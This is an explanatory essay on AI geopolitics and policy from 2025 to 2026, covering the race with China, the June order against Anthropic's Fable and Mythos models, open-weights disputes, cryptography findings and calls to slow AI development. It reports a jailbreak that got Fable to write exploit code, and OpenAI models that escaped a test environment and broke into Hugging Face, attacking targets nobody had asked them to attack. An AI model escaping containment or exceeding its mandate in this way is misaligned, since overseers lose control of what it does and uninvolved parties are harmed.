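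A few months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a programme could provoke an attack. They accepted that superintelligence might give one state complete dominance and that people might lose control of it. The three had strong credentials among both AI safety advocates and China hawks. Dan Hendrycks had organised the 2023 extinction statement, Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

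Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned from the position of the state that is behind. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals face domination. Either way, the rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by covertly sabotaging a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They argue that the threat of sabotage would keep any sensible government from openly trying for a monopoly, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

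Threatening sabotage is a third response to the danger, alongside racing and agreement, and it depends on its own doubtful premises. Each side must be able to see the other's project, reach it, and damage it without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, but they say that keeping the arrangement stable would take care, and they recommend clear rules of escalation, transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. The threat would be weaker against a project that was well hidden or spread over many sites.

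The paper supports some competition with China. It recommends that America make its own advanced chips and adopt AI weapons. It also recommends that governments track chips so that terrorists can't get them. The paper's support for competition helps explain how Wang could sign it a few weeks after he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement gave little sign that Wang opposed a bid for AI dominance.

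### Winning without superintelligence

When the Trump administration took up the race in 2025, it still treated China as the rival but mostly left out the fear of losing control of AI. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Vance also warned in the speech that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power.

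The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It opens by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) connects the plan with Trump's decision to rescind President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. The plan does recommend research into understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because the military can't rely on systems it can't predict. But it doesn't present loss of control as a reason to limit what companies build.

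Arbel and Tokson quote an instruction from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that the military must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is riskier. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that developers would have time to delay when a system looked unsafe, whereas Hegseth used the race as a reason not to delay. Anyone who cites Aschenbrenner's argument to support Hegseth's has dropped the premise that the leader will use its lead for safety.

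Dropping superintelligence also reversed the policy on selling AI chips to China. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If there is no decisive AI system to build first, winning the race means selling more than China does. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Amodei compares selling those chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that an American company made the casings. Sacks and Amodei both say that America must stay ahead of China, but they want opposite rules for exporting chips, the industry's most important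 export.

### How companies promoted the race

A 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traced how companies have used the AI race with China in their lobbying since 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

The companies cited competition with China to ask for many different things. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's firm told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including a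 request for looser copyright limits on training data. A political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Some of the promoters also earned money from the policies they recommended. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. During the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner's fund, which invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres, now manages more than $1.5 billion.

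In 2017, Altman warned people in American intelligence of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up, according to Transformer's account of reporting in The New Yorker. The claim about China was false or at least unsupported, and one official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Two years earlier, Altman had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, with Google as the rival.

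This is good evidence that companies found the race useful, but weaker evidence that they caused Washington to believe in it. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and the companies disagreed about policy. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia called them "misguided", each citing American leadership. Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the foundation paid for research centres and congressional fellowships that helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of containing China. That influence came largely from people who feared catastrophe from AI, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

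Transformer accepts that some promoters sincerely believe in the threat, but it prints no company's answer to its charges. Anthropic gave its reasons separately in *2028* (May 2026), which argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most advanced models, and that this lead would make both safety work and talks with China easier. In a close contest, it says, companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to require them. Anthropic would gain commercially because these policies would weaken its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to ignore it.

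### How much of the race is real

There is much better evidence that China can compete than that it is racing to build superintelligence. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released four months after Mythos, showed that Chinese labs can stay close. Anthropic also gives evidence of how the Chinese state uses AI. The army has bought systems based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the population on a scale that human officers could not manage.

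Anthropic also cites figures to support the claim that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are about current misuse, and don't show how a Chinese lab would handle a system that might escape control. But they make it harder to assume that Chinese labs would be as cautious as the leading American ones.

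The evidence that Beijing is racing towards AGI is thin. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one effort, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

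For these reasons Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", but he fears it could come true if China sees an American crash programme and starts its own. The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly accuses *Situational Awareness* of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner predicts.

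China could have a secret project that its public plans don't mention, and those plans could change. The finding that China is not racing yet also doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, because he claimed only that it would start once it understood the stakes. But he doesn't account for the fact that the trillion-dollar American programme he recommends, justified in public by a promise of "complete dominance", would be one of the most likely ways for Beijing to come to understand them.

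Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI would not last. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such finish line and its discoveries spread. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The release still showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model too. Moving faster can therefore speed up a rival. They argue that the only lasting way to win a military race would be to use the advantage to disable or subjugate China, and they want politicians who mean that to say so.

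Arbel and Tokson admit two difficulties. Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, though these depend on factories and skills that are harder to copy than software. An AI that improves itself might also advance too fast for anyone to catch up, but they doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

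Anthropic accepts part of Arbel and Tokson's argument. It agrees that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, though it writes that the contest is "in large part a race for compute" (computing power). It also agrees that Chinese labs copy American models, but blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres and fraudulent accounts, all of which governments could act against. Arbel and Tokson see the speed of copying as a reason to stop racing, while Anthropic sees it as a reason to tighten the controls. Experience could settle part of this disagreement. If enforcement improves and Chinese models still trail by only a few months, a lead of one or two years was probably never achievable.

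Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, challenges the administration's version more directly. He grants for the sake of argument that America should compete, and asks whether cutting safety rules would help. It would help only if America's lead lasted, the rules really slowed companies down, and the added speed did more for national security than the lost safeguards. He cites a Stanford index in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Those figures compare test scores from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't show how long a lead in superintelligence would last. But if leads are short, a government that gives up safety rules for speed accepts a lasting loss of protection for a temporary advantage. This objection applies fully to Vance but has little force against Amodei, who wants both safety rules and chip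 controls.

### Beijing's use of the danger

China's government also cites the dangers of AI to support policies that suit its own position. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for countries to test systems according to their level of risk. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive blocs and coercive measures that obstruct this, a clear objection to American chip controls. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become the preserve of a few countries and companies.

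Beijing adds the premise that the danger is shared, so every country needs a part in both the rules and the technology. Amodei starts from some of the same dangers and concludes that democracies must keep the chips away from China. Beijing's premise has some merit, because a country shut out of a technology has little reason to help govern it. But its proposals would require Washington to give up its main advantage, with no way to check what Chinese labs would do afterwards. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think no treaty can provide that assurance. Chinese labs' poor record of publishing safety tests also makes Beijing's language about human control less persuasive, although Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers and policy experts in China now worry about safety.

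Those people may have the most to lose from the race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant pointed to its first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for anyone in China arguing for safety guardrails. American advocates of coordination have a similar problem. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but America set the global standard.

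## Why were the same dangers cited in 2026 both to open and to restrict models?

In Washington, fear of China had mostly been a reason to let American companies build AI faster. In June 2026, partly because of that fear, the government cut off nearly everyone's access to one company's best models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

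### The June order

The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could use a jailbreak to turn the models to malicious ends. The method came from researchers at Amazon, who had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive reportedly helped set off the panic.

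Anthropic had given much the same warning in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview. The government added the premises that Fable's safeguards could not keep users away from those skills and that nationality was a good way to tell safe users from dangerous ones. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it. But Anthropic had proposed to sort users by vetting them, and the order also cut off foreign organisations among its vetted partners.

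Anthropic's main objection concerned marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what attackers could already do without it. It first named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a public model with similar abilities, and by the end of the month it had tested a wider set of models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. All eight models Anthropic tried could also write code to exploit the single flaw, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but other specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work.

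Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Code that shows an attacker how to exploit a flaw also shows a defender what to repair. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos called it foolish to shut down America's best tools while the Chinese were using and stockpiling such flaws. He and the government were both worried about China, but officials wanted to keep it from getting an American model, while Stamos expected China to use its own models whatever Washington did.

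The signatories claimed that attackers gained little from Fable and that defenders were harmed when it disappeared, but these claims are hard to reconcile. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same work as Fable, defenders also lost little. The signatories could reply that the other models shared only the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that Fable was better at other defensive work. But then an attacker who got past its safeguards might also gain something. Their case is easier to make for Mythos 5. According to Stamos, Mythos 5, unlike Fable, could turn a flaw into a complete automated attack, so defenders lost something that public models didn't offer. Only vetted organisations had access to it, and Amazon's finding concerned Fable.

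On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement had a drawback for defenders. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

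The day after the shutdown, Zhipu, a Chinese competitor, released the open model GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he had no words for a government that wanted to export advanced chips to China and keep Britain from using America's best models.

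### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models had escaped the isolated test environment and looked for the answers elsewhere.

Before Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that no "single company working in secret"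 would solve AI safety (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). He wanted every defender to have broad access to AI.

OpenAI drew mostly restrictive lessons from the Hugging Face incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, calls it a "warning shot". The company promised to isolate its tests better, monitor its models more closely, tighten access to their weights, and pace capability development when its safeguards needed time to keep up. It also expected other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable skills soon. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the incident and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI.

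*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, mostly sides with Hugging Face. It points out that the attack came from a closed model at a leading lab, and that the victim had less access to capable tools than the attacker did. This is good evidence that keeping weights closed does not prevent accidents inside a lab, but much weaker evidence that publishing them would be safer. The models attacked with their safeguards reduced, and people who download an open model can often remove its safeguards too.

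A company could solve the separate problem of blocked requests without publishing anything, by giving verified defenders a version of its model that accepts them. Mishcon de Reya prefers this kind of tiered access, and Anthropic introduced it in October. But it helps only defenders who have qualified beforehand, and the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

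Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, made the argument over open weights urgent. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The White House accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable. Officials considered sanctions on Chinese labs and, reportedly, a ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

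On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter hosted by Microsoft that argues against a crackdown on open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the first signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the closed-model companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Instead of signing, Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei on 27 July.

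The two sides agreed on the ban itself. Amodei wrote that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The two sides disagreed about what makes AI dangerous and what to do about it.

The signatories warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose failures outsiders may be unable to detect. Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases", and give customers more control. He did not address single points of failure, although his own company had just experienced one. In June, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to Fable in one evening because of a single government letter. No government could have cut off access that way to a model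 that customers had already downloaded.

Amodei fears a different kind of concentration, in which an authoritarian state has the world's strongest AI. He argued that open weights offer little protection against this, because the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

Both sides accept that nobody can take back published weights. The signatories concluded that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and, like the Mozilla statement of 2023, relied on outside scrutiny to make models safer. Amodei concluded that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. His reasoning is stronger here, because if harm appears after thousands of people have copied the weights, a new rule can affect only later models. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense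 for a product that its maker can recall. For open models, the tests would have to measure what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

The two texts use different examples to argue about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories wrote about cybersecurity, where they argued that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access would favour attackers, and gave biology as his example. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

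Both could be right, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, and nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. A single rule for all open models would then be wrong for one of the two fields. Amodei wanted rigorous testing to answer such questions, but tests before release can measure only what a model is able to do. Who benefits also depends on how quickly a hospital, for example, installs an update.

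The letter does not mention China by name. Its signatories wanted American open models to spread through the economy and warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". They said nothing about chip exports, though Nvidia, one of the first signatories, wanted Washington to loosen restrictions on them. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for targeted action against unlawful copying. Amodei said he wanted the same thing, but also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation by companies he says are backed by an authoritarian state. He and the signatories would probably disagree about which cases belong in that category.

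### What Anthropic asked for instead

Amodei bases his policies on two dangers. The main one, which he also raised in earlier essays, is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, could overtake the United States in AI. To prevent this, he again proposes keeping chips and chip-making equipment from China, and also proposes stopping large-scale distillation. He assumes that models improve with computing power, that China can't make enough good chips itself, and that distillation lets it get more out of the chips it has. He adds that the chip controls would make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.

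Amodei's second concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He supports mandatory testing for this reason. Although his reply is mainly about staying ahead of China, he notes that the testing would have to be global to work, so "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because of a shared interest in preventing biological weapons, as he argued in January.

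These policies are compatible, but each makes the other harder to carry out. Chip controls hold back China, whose government must consent to the testing, and Beijing could ask for an end to the controls in return. The testing also needs a penalty for failure. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that failed, Washington could forbid American businesses to use it, but Amodei had just explained why such a ban would not stop bad actors. For models made outside America, his answer to the second danger therefore depends heavily on cooperation, and he writes only two sentences on how that might come about.

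Mishcon de Reya argues that the part about China "is not a safety argument", since Anthropic sells models to the American government and objects only to the wrong state having them. This fairly describes Amodei's first danger, but he presents that danger as a matter of national security, and readers who share his view of the Chinese government have no reason to dismiss it. The law firm's comments on testing are more useful. It agrees with Anthropic that tests should be tied to capability and exempt smaller developers, but thinks AI labs should not set the threshold alone.

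### Did Anthropic argue both ways?

The Next Web accused Anthropic of having made the open-weights letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when it said that other models had the same capability as Fable. The Next Web argued that restricting one kind of model leaves the capability available to everyone except people who follow the rules. The letter's supporters say the same about a ban on Chinese models.

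The similarity between the two arguments does not make Anthropic inconsistent. In June it argued that one narrow jailbreak of one model added nothing new, not that restrictions are useless. In the same statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in July fit that description. On banning Chinese models, the issue where the comparison with June is closest, he agreed with the letter.

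The Next Web also offered the defence that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which differs from publishing a file that anyone can copy and modify forever. The events of June show why this difference matters. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and within weeks it had trained a classifier against Amazon's technique. It could also switch the model off when the government insisted. A developer can't do any of this with copies of an open model that other people run.

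But the charge is partly right. Anthropic tested other models to show that restricting Fable was unnecessary, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, was available for anyone to download. By that reasoning, each capable open model reduces the harm that the next release adds, whether that release is open or closed. If Kimi K3 can already do something dangerous, another company adds little harm by publishing a model with the same skill. Since Anthropic used this reasoning to defend its own product, it must also apply it when judging other companies' models.

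Amodei could avoid this by having the tests compare each model with what people can already get, but he doesn't say in his reply that they should. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks, proposed in June, does include this comparison, since its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* also points out that Anthropic had pushed harder for regulation than any other lab, yet disputed the seriousness of a security problem when the White House raised one. Anthropic had even proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to screen advanced models. But a company can support regulation without accepting every ruling, and this order came without the technical explanation that Anthropic thought such a process should require. A better test of its sincerity would be how it responds when the kind of regulator it proposed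 rules against it.

Anthropic's policy suits its business. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", and if the White House is right about Moonshot, Moonshot copied an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so the signatories had commercial interests too.

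Dean Ball argued that open weights slow investment in AI. Investors fund an expensive training run because they expect the model to earn the money back, and it will earn less if customers can soon download something nearly as good. Someone who wants America to build faster can cite this argument against open release, while someone who fears loss of control can cite it in favor, since less money for the largest models should slow progress.

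Ball had speculated similarly about the June order, suggesting that people who fear for humanity's survival, perhaps including some Anthropic staff, might welcome it because it could slow AI down. Open release is a less reliable way to slow AI down, because it also helps the developers who are behind and so produces the closer race that worried Bostrom. The effect on investment may also be small so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and according to Axios its customers kept paying premium prices through the summer.

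The companies agreed more easily on helping defenders. In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. It called for a global surge in repairs while defenders still had time. The letter repeated the warning Anthropic gave in April but took no position on who should hold the weights.

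### The cryptography findings of December

The argument returned in December over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. On 28 July, Anthropic had already published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

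The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026), because the world was already replacing older encryption with post-quantum methods, which should withstand quantum computers. Researchers could therefore test the candidate methods before everyone depended on them. Green added that this would not hold if AI could solve all of the hard mathematical problems on which such methods rely.

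The next findings concerned cryptography already in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-making and code-breaking agency, responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to people who spoke to The New York Times. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had complied.

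On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the research, according to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026). They were also adding safeguards to their public and internal models to prevent their use in such attacks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026).

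The companies defended their testing by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

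Goldwasser and American intelligence officials both thought others might learn to break today's encryption, but in different ways. VandeHei reports that some officials feared China would steal the labs' work. A pause reduces the danger if theft is the likely route, because each new result gives a spy more to take. But if other researchers will make the same discoveries themselves, a pause mostly means that defenders learn of a weakness later, perhaps from an attack.

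Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser's argument, because a third lab could probably do the same. But both are among the best-equipped labs in the world, and if breaking encryption takes enormous computing power, a rival with fewer chips may need much longer. Tighter security at the labs, which Aschenbrenner wanted in 2024, would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research.

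The public can't easily judge how the government weighs these risks. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei praised the cooperation over encryption as "smart, proactive thinking". Secrecy makes sense when an explanation might help an attacker, but this process is far from the transparent one that Anthropic asked for in June, and outsiders can't check whether a model was dangerous or whether its rivals could already do the same things.

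With or without a pause, people are safe from these weaknesses only once they have replaced the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Organisations that take longer benefit most if a pause holds and are most at risk if another lab finds the weaknesses first.

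## What did different camps make of the warnings of autumn 2026?

The disputes over Fable, open weights and encryption were mostly about people misusing AI. During the same months, on 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies warned of a different danger in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Researchers call this process, in which AI improves itself, recursive self-improvement. Willison lists Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

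By December, people who believed this danger, or one close to it, was real had called for a ban on superintelligence, slower AI development, mandatory publication of model weights, and chip controls against China.

### What the insiders asked for

In their warning, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop what it would take to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. They wanted the option of slowing down, but did not say when anyone should use it. Some signatories went a little further in their comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

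ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a CNN report that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. The report overstates their request. A government could grant it in full by funding years of research on how to verify a slowdown, without slowing any company.

The warning reached a mass audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people.

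Coxon's first post, which had 169 million views by 13 September, described a danger and contained an accusation, but no policy. Anyone who read only that post missed the possible policy in his sixth. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), Coxon wrote there that a fix "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He had also objected to the final stage of building superintelligence being "launched from a private company's Slack", so he wanted someone other than the companies to decide.

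Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and did not work on safety, so he was not an ideal witness on the company, but his colleagues backed him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company has no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

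This is one expert's judgement, but it is not unusual. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent put the probability of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Smith could not explain why Coxon's posts spread so much further than news of earlier resignations over the same fear.

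### A ban or a slower pace

Senator Bernie Sanders took the warning furthest. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, but Sanders, according to Smith, was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. As paddo points out, Sanders had started before Coxon resigned, so the resignation helped publicize the bill but did not prompt it.

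Supporters of such a ban have to believe that lawmakers can define superintelligence clearly enough for a court to convict someone of building it, and that an American ban would help even if other countries kept developing it. The ban would at least remove the danger of an uncontrolled American system. But if a Chinese lab would build superintelligence a few months later, a national ban would mainly delay it by those months, and Sanders would need the international cooperation he had already called for alongside two Chinese scientists.

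Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, including at Anthropic. His second was that OpenAI's models had behaved like a fanatical collective in the attack on Hugging Face, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

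Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training".

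Amodei had signed the July letter, and he used its phrase. The employees wanted the ability to slow down one day, but he thought it was already time to do so. He said he had not thought so in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Researchers would therefore have learned little from the extra time, and he compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

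Coxon and Amodei both wanted slower progress, and Coxon raised a ban only as a possibility. So paddo goes too far in saying that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite". They did disagree about who should decide. Coxon didn't trust companies that believe nobody else will act responsibly, and Amodei's first step was a promise by one of those companies.

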